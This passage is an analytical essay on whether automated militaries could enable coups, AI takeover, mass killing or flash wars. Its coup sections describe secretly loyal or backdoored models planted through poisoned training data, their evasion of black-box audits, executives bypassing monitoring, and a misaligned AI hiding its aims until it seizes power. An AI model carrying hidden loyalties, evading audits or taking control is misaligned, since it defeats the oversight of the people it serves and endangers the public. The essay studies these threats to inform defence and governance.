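Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the robot-factory stage, the number of robots could at first double in about a year. They use two methods, and the one they trust more compares the value of what a factory makes with what the factory costs. In 2022, US manufacturing added value worth about 48% of its buildings and equipment, so it could double its factories in roughly two years if it made nothing else. They then assume that AI management would speed this up two to four times.

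Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot costs about $100,000 and could do about $240,000 of work a year if it worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, because the robots would also need new factories and rushing construction is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because cheap AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's price.

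Both methods assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. On that assumption, the note predicts that the doubling will speed up, because making more robots teaches people and machines to make them more cheaply. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, for example, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so after just over five years there would be 512 times as many robots. The note acknowledges that this ignores resource limits and describes itself as rough. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

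### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar answer in 2026, which he discussed on Forethought's podcast. He used governments' input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He estimated that it could double about every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

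A toy economy with invented numbers shows why free labour matters. It has $100 of machines, which produce $120 of goods a year. Materials and energy use up $40, and replacing worn-out machines takes $10. Workers and owners consume another $50, which leaves $20 for new machines, so the economy grows 20% a year and doubles in just under four years. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes the $50, it also goes into new machines, for a total of $70. The economy then grows 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. The real tables apply the same calculation to many industries at once, so that growth in steel also requires growth in the electricity and ore that steelmaking uses.

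This method covers more than Davidson and Hadshar's factory comparison, which leaves out mines and power stations. Its main assumption is that robots can do every job, including repairs. It also requires somebody to put nearly all output into growth instead of consumption. Binder argues that competition would push countries to do this, because any country that held back would fall behind. A government in a major war might do it, but voters in peacetime have never accepted anything close to it.

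### Mines, chips, power and permits

The usual objection to annual doubling is that some inputs can't keep up. Binder doesn't think a shortage of raw materials is a hard barrier. That is probably right about the amount of metal in the ground, but a new mine often takes a decade or more to open. An average over the whole economy can hide this delay, because extra gears can't make up for missing copper wiring in a robot. The economy can grow faster than its slowest essential input only if it finds a substitute.

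Chip production looks harder to automate than mining. Robots need processors, and the AI that directs them needs far more in data centres. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and contain parts from many specialised suppliers. Robots could learn to assemble those machines, but they would need many rare skills, each of which only a few thousand people have today.

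Energy would become more of a problem as production grew. If production doubled every year for five years, electricity demand would grow about 32-fold unless factories became more efficient. Factories could also make solar panels, but the panels need land and grid connections, both of which require approval. Regulation slows all of this down, but it would slow weapons production much less, since governments in a hurry to arm tend to exempt themselves.

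Output of a single product has sometimes grown very fast. By Denain and Rivière's count, American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before demand from the Second World War began and 2.8-fold a year afterward. But the US did this partly by converting car factories to military work, which a country can't do for everything at once. No large economy has sustained growth much above 10% a year, which means doubling about every seven years, so annual doubling would be unprecedented. I don't think that rules it out, since no economy has ever been able to manufacture its own workers, but we should not treat a doubling time of one year as the default.

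### Which people are hardest to replace?

The easiest people to replace are those who fly, watch screens and plan, because software can do their work without new robots. Mechanics and armourers are harder to replace because their tasks vary widely, and they often work outdoors and on damaged equipment. Technicians who install and fix factory machines are harder to replace for similar reasons. The specialists needed for advanced chips are probably the hardest to replace, because there are so few places to learn their work.

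When this could change depends mostly on when robots become generally useful. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. If the world then had 3 million capable robots, each working three shifts, they would do the work of 9 million people, while US manufacturing alone employs more than 12 million. If their number then doubled every year, as Binder's estimate suggests, there would be about 100 million by 2035. So replacing most of the people in the supply chain before the mid-2030s looks unlikely even if everything goes fast, and capable robots may well arrive later than 2027.

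A state could automate the assembly of one type of drone much sooner and keep buying chips and motors from ordinary companies. Those companies could stop deliveries, which matters in a long war where both sides lose drones every day. It matters much less for a single large attack, because the drones would already be built.

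## Could automated forces help a few people, or an AI, to seize power?

A coup is the clearest case of a single act for which the weapons would already exist. The fullest argument that AI could make coups easier is the April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A coup needs soldiers who go along with it. Mature democracies have few coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
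2. AI will surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and will control robots that can fully replace soldiers.
3. Competition will push armies to field these robots widely, though perhaps not everywhere.
4. One person or a small group could gain control of enough of them, openly or in secret.
5. So a small group, or even one person, could seize power without human supporters, even in an established democracy.

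The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which describes AI far beyond that of 2025, as Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, and calculated that by 2030 a company might run one to ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working five times as many hours as a person. That calculation covers only mental work. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but a low price wouldn't help a plotter if the robot couldn't clear a building. By late 2026 AI models could out-argue champion debaters, while Ukraine's ground robots mostly carried supplies, so the physical half of the premise is much further from being met.

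The fourth premise depends on how many machines are "enough". In the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the host, Filan, that 10% of a force might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Filan had objected that two thirds of an army should beat one third. Davidson agreed, as long as the two thirds know they are all on the same side, which human soldiers in a coup usually don't.

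Whether a plotter could seize power with a robot army depends on the rule someone chose beforehand for what the robots do when command is disputed. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots and 1,000 of them obey the plotter. If the other 9,000 wait while politicians argue about who may command them, the plotter has the only active force. If more than 1,000 of them defend the legislature, they outnumber the plotter's robots. But a robot that decides for itself which government is legitimate is also dangerous, because it could be wrong or be fooled.

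### A president whose robots obey him

Davidson distinguishes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, someone who already governs removes the checks on their own power, often over many years. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

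Robots would help the second kind most directly, because a president can insist that they obey the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. This route requires no hacking or brilliant strategy, and Davidson doubts that the president would have to shoot many people. He could ignore a court, send robots to clear the resulting protest, and dismiss or jail officials who objected, until everyone could see that nothing would stop him.

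For this to work, robots must have replaced a good part of the army, they must follow rules that put one person first, and legislators and judges must have let it happen. All of them could notice, since the president would be acting in the open. Davidson told Filan that this openness helps the president, because investigators can expose a hidden plot but have nothing to expose when a president claims a legal right to command. Davidson reads the US Constitution as limiting the president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text would make a loyal robot army illegal, since it was written without robots in mind.

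So far, soldiers have been the obstacle to using an army to seize power. Davidson described American troops as strongly opposed to breaking the law, and said that President Trump had run into friction with the military when he wanted its help to deter protests. Military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether they are legal. If armies replace those operators without changing this arrangement, nobody will check whether orders are legal.

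Automated surveillance is further along than robot soldiers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching a population, as well as software that censors at scale. A ruler can already do without many of the watchers, but still needs police officers to make arrests.

Davidson thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at greatest risk of this kind of coup, because their leaders already hold much of the power it would give them. There, robots would mostly protect a ruler from his own generals.

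### A loyalty that the buyers can't see

A company that sells AI to an army has no legal right to command that army, so it would have to hide any control it gained. It could do this by giving the AI a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, following Kwon and colleagues, defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty can be narrow, with one cue triggering one fixed action, or broad, with the model deciding for itself when and how to help.

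Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms maker that had staged a coup with its own weapons. He said this was because weapons need soldiers, whom the maker doesn't command, and because armies buy from several makers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would have no need to collude with others. In Forethought's account, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on until one of them designs systems for the army.

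A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, sets out three conditions for a catastrophe of this kind:

- The plotter can train the loyalty to work as intended.
- The model can hide it.
- The model is capable enough, and well enough placed, to act on it.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The post describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models became broadly malicious, even asserting that AIs should enslave humans. People would notice a planted loyalty that spread like that. But the post reports that in two later experiments the loyalties stayed within their intended limits.

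One of those experiments also tested whether auditors could find the loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first models that researchers deliberately built with narrow secret loyalties. Five "black-box" methods, which examine only a model's output, largely failed to detect the loyalties.

The training data looks like a better place to search. In this experiment, between 3.125% and 12.5% of it was planted. At the lowest share, one example in 32, an auditor who read 100 random examples would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one planted example (1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰). The auditor would still have to recognise it, and would need the complete training records, which the people most likely to have planted it could withhold.

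*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that a deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is very far from planning a coup for him, and outsiders can evidently notice it, but a model that leaned toward one person did reach the public.

Contractors and military security staff could also notice a plot. Davidson pointed out to Filan that a general AI model would probably not control the drones itself. An army would use hundreds of specialised programs on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the loyal model would have to design them all to ultimately answer to one person while other people reviewed the designs. Any saved copy of the model would remain as evidence, and a test invented five years later could expose it.

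The LessWrong post argues that secret loyalties are easier to catch than accidental misalignment, partly because a human has to order them. A company could search the messages its staff send to its AI systems. Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to named people, perhaps 25 prime suspects, or up to 2,000 if they include every insider with the right access. These checks seem a good defence against a rogue engineer but a poor one against a chief executive, because senior executives can bypass monitoring, according to the same post.

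### Hacked armies and private ones

Plotters might also take control of an army's machines by hacking them. The army would have to rely heavily on autonomous systems, and the plotters would have to be far better at hacking than the defenders. The systems would also need to share weaknesses, or the plotters would have to break into each type separately. Forethought thinks shared weaknesses are plausible if one company's AI designs most military systems in a hurry and reuses software across them.

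Operators would notice as soon as their machines stopped responding, but the plotters might need only a few hours of confusion. Forethought accepts that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup this way, although armies are already vulnerable to hackers. The drones in Ukraine support that view, because they come from many firms, most have their own pilot, and those without a radio link can't take new orders from anyone, including an intruder.

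The last route is to build a new force in secret. A president could abuse military procurement to equip a personal guard, or a company could make its own weapons. The company would need AI that designs weapons far better than everyone else's, and factories that need almost no workers. Davidson conceded to Filan that this route depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do.

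Today a private army would need so many workers and suppliers that the authorities would hear of it long before it was ready. A company's internal use of unreleased AI would be harder for them to detect. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that such use could let a company accumulate power undetected, and wrote that governance of internal use appeared to be absent.

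Factories are harder to hide than software, though, and making millions of robots a year would take several very large ones. In Forethought's scenario, everyone knows about the company's huge robot industry, and nobody objects until the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive then orders the robots to make tiny drones for use against key officials. Inspectors in that case would have to guess what the company might later do with factories they already knew about. A hidden stock of small drones is more plausible than a hidden robot factory, because production can start in workshops. The drones could kill a country's leaders, but they couldn't then collect taxes or run the ministries.

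### When the AI is the plotter

A misaligned AI holds no office, so it can't openly demand that an army obey it. It would need a human to act for it, or a hidden disposition, much like a secret loyalty, to serve its own goals. Nobody would have planted that disposition, so there would be no incriminating message in the logs and no list of suspects to test the AI's loyalty to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that misalignment could affect several companies' models at once, if the underlying problem is too hard for any of them to solve. One human plotter is unlikely to gain access to every company.

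Davidson still expects secret loyalties to become feasible first. He told Filan that a plotter could use a million AI systems to coach a model to pass specific tests, whereas a misaligned model would have to work out on its own how to pass tests it had never seen.

People might do the hardest part of a takeover for such an AI. Suppose a president plans a coup with a robot army that only appears to be loyal to him. He would rush the machines into service, shut out the officers and engineers who might object, and disarm anyone who could resist him. These people might otherwise have noticed that the AI had aims of its own. Forethought expects that such a coup could well succeed until the AI took power from the coup's leader.

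Filan hoped this danger would deter company leaders. Anyone who gives an AI a hidden goal has to wonder whether it already had a different one, and even a one in twenty chance that it did seems like a big risk for someone with a comfortable life.

How well that works depends on how much the person wants power. If they value their current life at 1 and losing everything at 0, and the 5% risk from the AI is the only risk, a coup is worth trying when they value ruling the country at more than 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If the coup also has a 50% chance of ordinary failure, leading to prison or death, they must value ruling at more than 1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5), or about 2.1. With these invented numbers, the ordinary risk of failure is a much stronger deterrent than the risk from the AI.

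Davidson also doubted that planting a loyalty in a model would make a leader more worried about it if the company already considered it safe enough to release. He did accept Filan's point that a plotter would need to get the AI into the army faster than rival companies got theirs in, which a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do.

People could still use AI to seize power even if they had better control over it. Filan observed that a president who wanted a loyal robot army would need a method for making an AI do what one person wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate problem from takeover by the AI itself, and argues that solving AI alignment would leave many such problems unsolved.

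### Would a plotter need robots at all?

An AI might do great harm without any robots. It could attack power grids through their computers, persuade people to act for it, or hire them for small jobs whose purpose they didn't know. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a comparison with the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%. According to the paper, a misaligned AI could conceivably organise a similar event by coordinating people remotely. But Chile's plotters came from the military and had soldiers to command, and the comparison doesn't explain how an AI would get soldiers.

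In Forethought's more specific version, most officers in an army come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters take control of it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh was right that officers join the side they expect to win, the officers would then carry out the coup themselves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also ranks control of robots as the most distant of three capabilities that could make a secret loyalty catastrophic. The other two are automated AI research and superhuman persuasion, and the post suggests that any one of the three would probably be enough.

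Robots seem to matter more after a takeover than during it. Davidson told Filan about a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. An AI that relied on persuasion would have similar trouble, because the changes of opinion that AI produced in the British experiments mostly faded within ten months. Hired helpers can quit, talk to the police or ask for more money. Cyberattacks can cut off a city's power, but they can't do physical work such as guarding a prison.

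A ruler with enough capable robots would have none of these problems. He could even replace his closest allies, which is why Forethought fears atrocities after such a coup. The objection is therefore sound for sudden harm and for how a coup might begin, but much weaker for lasting rule.

### Who would run the power stations?

An AI needs chips and electricity, and in 2026 people make both. If it killed most of them, it would soon run out of spare parts and fuel, so even an AI that placed no value on human life would have a reason to keep people alive, at least for now. A human dictator is in the same position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that past regimes, even those that committed terrible crimes, relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

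An AI that needs human workers has a reason not to kill them, but this protects fewer people than it first appears to. The AI would need the workers who run mines, grids and chip plants, and the people who feed them, but not everyone. It might not hold back at all if it expected its developers to switch it off tomorrow, or if it overestimated what its robots could do. The need for workers also does little to prevent a seizure of power, because a ruler who depends on workers wants them alive and obedient.

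Robots would gradually weaken the restraint that comes from an AI needing human workers. Even if production grows fast, there would probably be too few capable robots to replace a large country's workforce before the mid-2030s. Until then, an AI would probably lose much more than it gained by killing people indiscriminately.

The worrying period may come before machines can replace workers, because a robot that can guard a gate is probably easier to build than one that can repair the equipment behind it. For some years, machines might be able to coerce workers but not do their jobs. The workers could still strike, but only if they understood what was happening.

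### Would the rest of the army fight back?

Armies will mix people and machines for a long time, with equipment from rival suppliers and units loyal to the government. Filan asked why the plotters' opponents wouldn't use AI against them. Davidson answered that outsiders can't load their own software onto government-owned robots. Resistance would have to come from units with their own equipment.

The earlier example of two colonels suggests how those units might behave. If Colonel B's barracks are full of machines that everyone knows will obey the plotter, Colonel A no longer has to guess which side B's forces will take, and he joins the coup even though he prefers the government. However, A was reluctant to resist partly because his soldiers would have to shoot at B's. Few soldiers would be as reluctant to shoot at robots, so A might fight if he thought he could win.

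Rival suppliers may offer less protection than they seem to. In a hypothetical case, a plotter has an independent 30% chance of gaining control of each supplier's machines.

| Share of the robots the plotter controls | One supplier | Ten equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth | 30% | 97% |
| At least half | 30% | 15% |
| All | 30% | Under 0.001% |

If the plotter needs half the robots, buying from ten suppliers halves the risk. But if Davidson is right that a tenth would be enough while the rest stand idle, buying from ten suppliers makes a successful coup much more likely. So an army that buys from many companies also needs units that will act against a small rebellion.

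Suppliers can also check each other's models before anything goes wrong. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests giving models from different companies the same problem and having each verify the others' work. But the paper also says that one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the others, which would leave nobody able to check it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe would follow. An account of how one would happen has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Of the four routes, the president with loyal robots comes closest to meeting that standard, because the corrections are courts and legislatures, which depend on somebody with force being willing to back them. The private army is furthest from meeting it, because so many people would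 have to overlook its factories or misjudge their purpose.

### Rulers who need their citizens less

People could lose their influence over governments without anyone plotting to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them, and that this may matter even more than elections. States need tax revenue, so they have reason to educate people and keep them productive. They need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they would have to attack. They also need officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion. AI could take over much of the taxable work, the policing and the paperwork, and each step would look attractive because of benefits such as lower crime and less petty corruption.

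Invented numbers can illustrate the tax argument. A government collects $100, of which $80 comes from people's wages and spending and $20 from companies. A general strike that halves the revenue from people costs it $40. If AI companies come to provide $80 and people only $20, the same strike costs it $10. The government would then rely heavily on a few AI companies, whose owners would gain the leverage that ordinary taxpayers had lost.

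Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and officials, so oil reduced only its dependence on their taxes.

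A government could tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, because people who live on state payments have little leverage over the state. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or lose their freedom entirely. Their argument is least convincing on how the first would lead to the second. A state that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to look after them, but that alone gives it no reason to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that a state might come to treat its citizens as a threat.

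The order in which these changes come probably matters a great deal. Citizens who have lost their economic leverage can still protest in the streets while the police and soldiers are human, and hope, as the crowds in Moscow did, that they won't attack. A state that automated its security forces first would meet less resistance to later automation.

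## Could automated weapons kill on a mass scale, or start a war nobody ordered?

Someone who only wants to kill may need obedient machines for an hour, whereas a ruler needs them for years. Some researchers think autonomous weapons could therefore let one person cause as many deaths as once took an army. Others worry that automated forces on opposing sides could start a war nobody chose by reacting to each other faster than people could intervene. In both cases, there would be few soldiers who could refuse to take part.

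### The argument from scale

In *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, argues that to do twice as much harm with guns, an army needs twice as many soldiers as well as twice as many guns. One person could activate a swarm of autonomous weapons of any size, so the harm would depend only on how many weapons that person had.

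Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls such swarms "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction" in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. He worries much less about autonomous tanks, which cost millions of dollars each and are hard to hide. He says small groups can already make a working prototype of a drone that hunts a particular person, and that the remaining barrier is mass production.

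Russell and the institute dramatised the idea in *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. An executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive, and claims that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. The film drew more than two million views within weeks, and campaigners showed it at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva.

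Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, made a narrower case in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He applied the label only to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous, because they could cause mass harm with no person involved who could spare civilians. In a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he compared their potential death toll to the tens of thousands killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but accepted that they would not match larger nuclear weapons. A UN commission's 1948 definition covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Kallenborn's case therefore depends on whether a swarm could kill tens of thousands.

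### Scharre's reply

Paul Scharre thought the film failed as an argument. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments will be unable to keep them away from terrorists.
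- Terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

His main objection was that people can defend against small drones by jamming them, shooting them down, catching them in nets or sending other drones after them. He suggested that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film, and told Breaking Defense that a bigger threat would give more people a reason to invest in countermeasures.

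A palm-sized drone also has a small battery and can carry very little, so it can't fly far or get through a wall. In the film, larger drones blast holes for the small ones, but Scharre replied that defenders could add more layers of protection. An attacker could also use a truck or a bigger aircraft to bring small drones close, but guards might notice the vehicle.

Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018 that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Neither side had much evidence then, but the war in Ukraine has since tested several of the assumptions.

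Governments have produced small armed drones by the million. Defences exist, but they let many drones through. In February 2025, RUSI researchers estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot and the part of the front. States, at least, can also launch large coordinated attacks. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack several air bases. President Zelensky said that the operation took about a year and a half to prepare and used as many operators as drones. Autonomous drones might have needed only a few operators, but smuggling them would have taken just as many people.

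### What drones have done in Ukraine

UN human rights monitors in Ukraine verified about 2,500 civilian deaths in 2025. Short-range drones caused nearly 600 of them, more than twice as many as in 2024. The real totals are probably higher, because the monitors count only deaths they can confirm.

Drones have killed many more soldiers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that up to 325,000 Russian soldiers had died in the war in Ukraine, or about 85,000 a year. Ukrainian commanders credit drones with around 70% of casualties. If that share also holds for deaths, drones killed roughly 60,000 Russian soldiers a year. Ukraine acquired almost 2 million drones in 2024, or about 33 for each of those deaths. This figure is crude because many drones scouted, attacked vehicles or were never used, and the estimates come from different years.

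The film assumes a much higher kill rate. At $500 each, a common price for a simple attack drone, $25 million buys 50,000 drones. They would kill 50,000 people if each one killed one person, but only about 1,500 at the kill rate in Ukraine.

A city's residents would be easier targets than soldiers, who have trenches, jammers and nets. A UN commission of inquiry reported in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians around Kherson since the previous July, and concluded that the attacks were deliberate. The pilots could see their victims on camera and attacked anyway, so human control was not a moral check there. Autonomy could have allowed more attacks, because each pilot has time to hunt only a limited number of people.

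Russia's long-range raids show that launching many drones doesn't guarantee mass killing. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched about 800 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said it had stopped more than 90% of them, and fewer than ten people were reported killed. Russia aimed many of its raids at power stations and factories, so a raid meant to kill as many people as possible would probably kill more.

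Very few fully autonomous attacks are on record. The strike on Zaporizhzhia and the test near Bakhmut reportedly used about 16 drones and killed five people. We probably know about these attacks because they killed somebody, so we can't infer much from them about the typical success rate.

### Nuclear weapons and machetes

For comparison, the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns. The two drone rows below are hypothetical, based on the rough Ukrainian rate and the film's assumption.

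| Attack | Deaths | People who carried it out | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 | 175,000–210,000 | 2–5 |
| Firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945 | About 100,000 | About 3,000 aircrew | About 30 |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | About 140,000 by the end of the year | 12 aboard the bomber | About 12,000 |
| 1,000 autonomous drones, Ukrainian rate | 30 | 1 | 30 |
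| 1,000 autonomous drones, every one kills | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Ordinary weapons can kill as many people as nuclear ones, but only with an enormous number of people willing to kill. A drone swarm would require far fewer. But 1,000 drones would kill far fewer people than one atomic bomb, and somebody would have to make, store and prepare them all. The tens of thousands of deaths Kallenborn describes would require tens of thousands of drones, even if none failed. Drones would matter most for groups that can't get a nuclear weapon. The United States needed a workforce of more than 100,000 to build its first nuclear weapons.

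Drones could also be more tempting to use than a nuclear weapon, because they leave buildings standing and could be programmed to look for a particular kind of person. Jones warns that this could make ethnic cleansing easier. Recognition software makes many mistakes, but somebody planning a massacre may not care, and could therefore skip much of the engineering that makes autonomous weapons acceptable to a careful army.

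Scharre seems right that the film exaggerates what small drones can do, and Russell seems right that the number of people needed would stop being the main limit on harm. Supply and defences would limit it instead. A small group would struggle to get thousands of drones, so states, and anyone who gains control of a state's stockpile, pose a much greater danger.

### How a flash war would work

The standard model for a war that nobody ordered is a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, below its previous close. Most of the fall took a few minutes, and most of it reversed within about 20 more. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what happened in a joint report that September:

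1. An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to recent trading volume and ignored the price.
2. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.
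4. Other firms' programs stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which removed many of the remaining buyers.
5. The futures exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered.

Nobody wanted a crash, and most of the programs did roughly what their owners had asked, but the way they reacted to one another was dangerous. Scharre worries that automated weapons could start a "flash war" in the same way. Suppose two navies face each other, and each has set its automated defences to answer any attack at once with somewhat greater force. One system mistakes a stray drone for an attack and fires. The other side's system detects the fire and answers it. The first system is now under real attack, so correcting the original mistake would no longer stop the exchange. By the time the admirals understand what is happening, both navies have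 lost ships and each believes the other started it.

A hypothetical example shows how both speed and the rules for responding affect escalation. If each reply is 1.5 times as large as the one before, an exchange that starts with one drone reaches 58 drones after ten replies and more than 3,000 after twenty. At ten seconds per reply, twenty replies take just over three minutes. If a person took 20 minutes to approve each reply, the same exchange would take almost seven hours, enough time for the two sides to talk by phone. If each reply were 0.8 times as large as the one before, the exchange would die out at any speed.

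One restrained side can be enough to stop escalation. If one navy answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, the force shrinks by 10% every two replies, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. But the restrained side would take more losses along the way, which its commanders might not accept. Neither navy would know beforehand how strongly the other's weapons were set to respond.

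Markets also have protections that wars lack. An exchange can stop all its traders, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Trading firms can test their programs on real markets every day, whereas armies can't test theirs against an enemy's secret software. Jones cites a war game by the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game shows that players can escalate this way, but not how often armies would.

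The comparison is less worrying for missiles and ships because they take time to travel. Scharre therefore expects that even a heavily automated missile exchange could last several hours. He expects cyberattacks to escape human control much sooner, because some have disabled infrastructure in seconds.

Even if automated weapons start a clash, political leaders have some control over whether it becomes a war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran didn't widen the fighting, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. An automated clash might kill far more people and leave leaders less willing to back down, but in most cases someone would still have to decide to go to war. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because leaders may have only minutes to decide.

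### Petrov and the Dead Hand

Petrov's false alarm in 1983 began when satellites registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches. Scharre argues that an automated system in his place would have done whatever its designers programmed it to do. It might not have been able to doubt the warning the way Petrov did.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, objected that a modern language model might reason much as Petrov did. Scharre accepted that it might, but doubted that anyone could know how reliably. There are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train a model on, and no way to test its judgement under real conditions. Bad data can also mislead a system that works as designed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, an intelligence programme that looked for signs of a coming American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers got credit for filing reports,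 so they filed bogus ones.

He would rather have officers ask AI to make the best case that an alarm is false. It might suggest a training tape, a research rocket or a faulty sensor for them to check. A mistake by the AI would then tend to delay a launch instead of causing one. But delay is a problem for leaders who fear losing their missiles on the ground, because they want to launch before enemy warheads land.

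The Petrov story probably overstates how much depended on one man. He could not launch anything. His report went to commanders who would have had to decide whether to launch. Radar would soon have shown them that no missiles were coming, though we can't know whether they would have waited for that.

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons with a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could activate it during a crisis, and its sensors would then monitor for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch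 orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the launch decision to the officers.

Perimeter reduced the number of people needed for a nuclear war to a handful. Yet Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, argued that it made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the warning was true. This is a serious argument, because pressure to decide within minutes makes false alarms so dangerous. But the argument depends on the sensors being right and the officers surviving, and nobody could test either under real conditions. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter the United States.

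In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States already had this policy, and Britain and France had made similar statements. Scharre called the agreement significant and wanted Russia to join. However, he thinks such a promise is hard to verify, since outsiders can count missile silos but can't see what a country's software does. The promise is also narrow, because a president could keep full control of the decision while software supplied the warning, the assessment and the list of options.

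### Language models in war games

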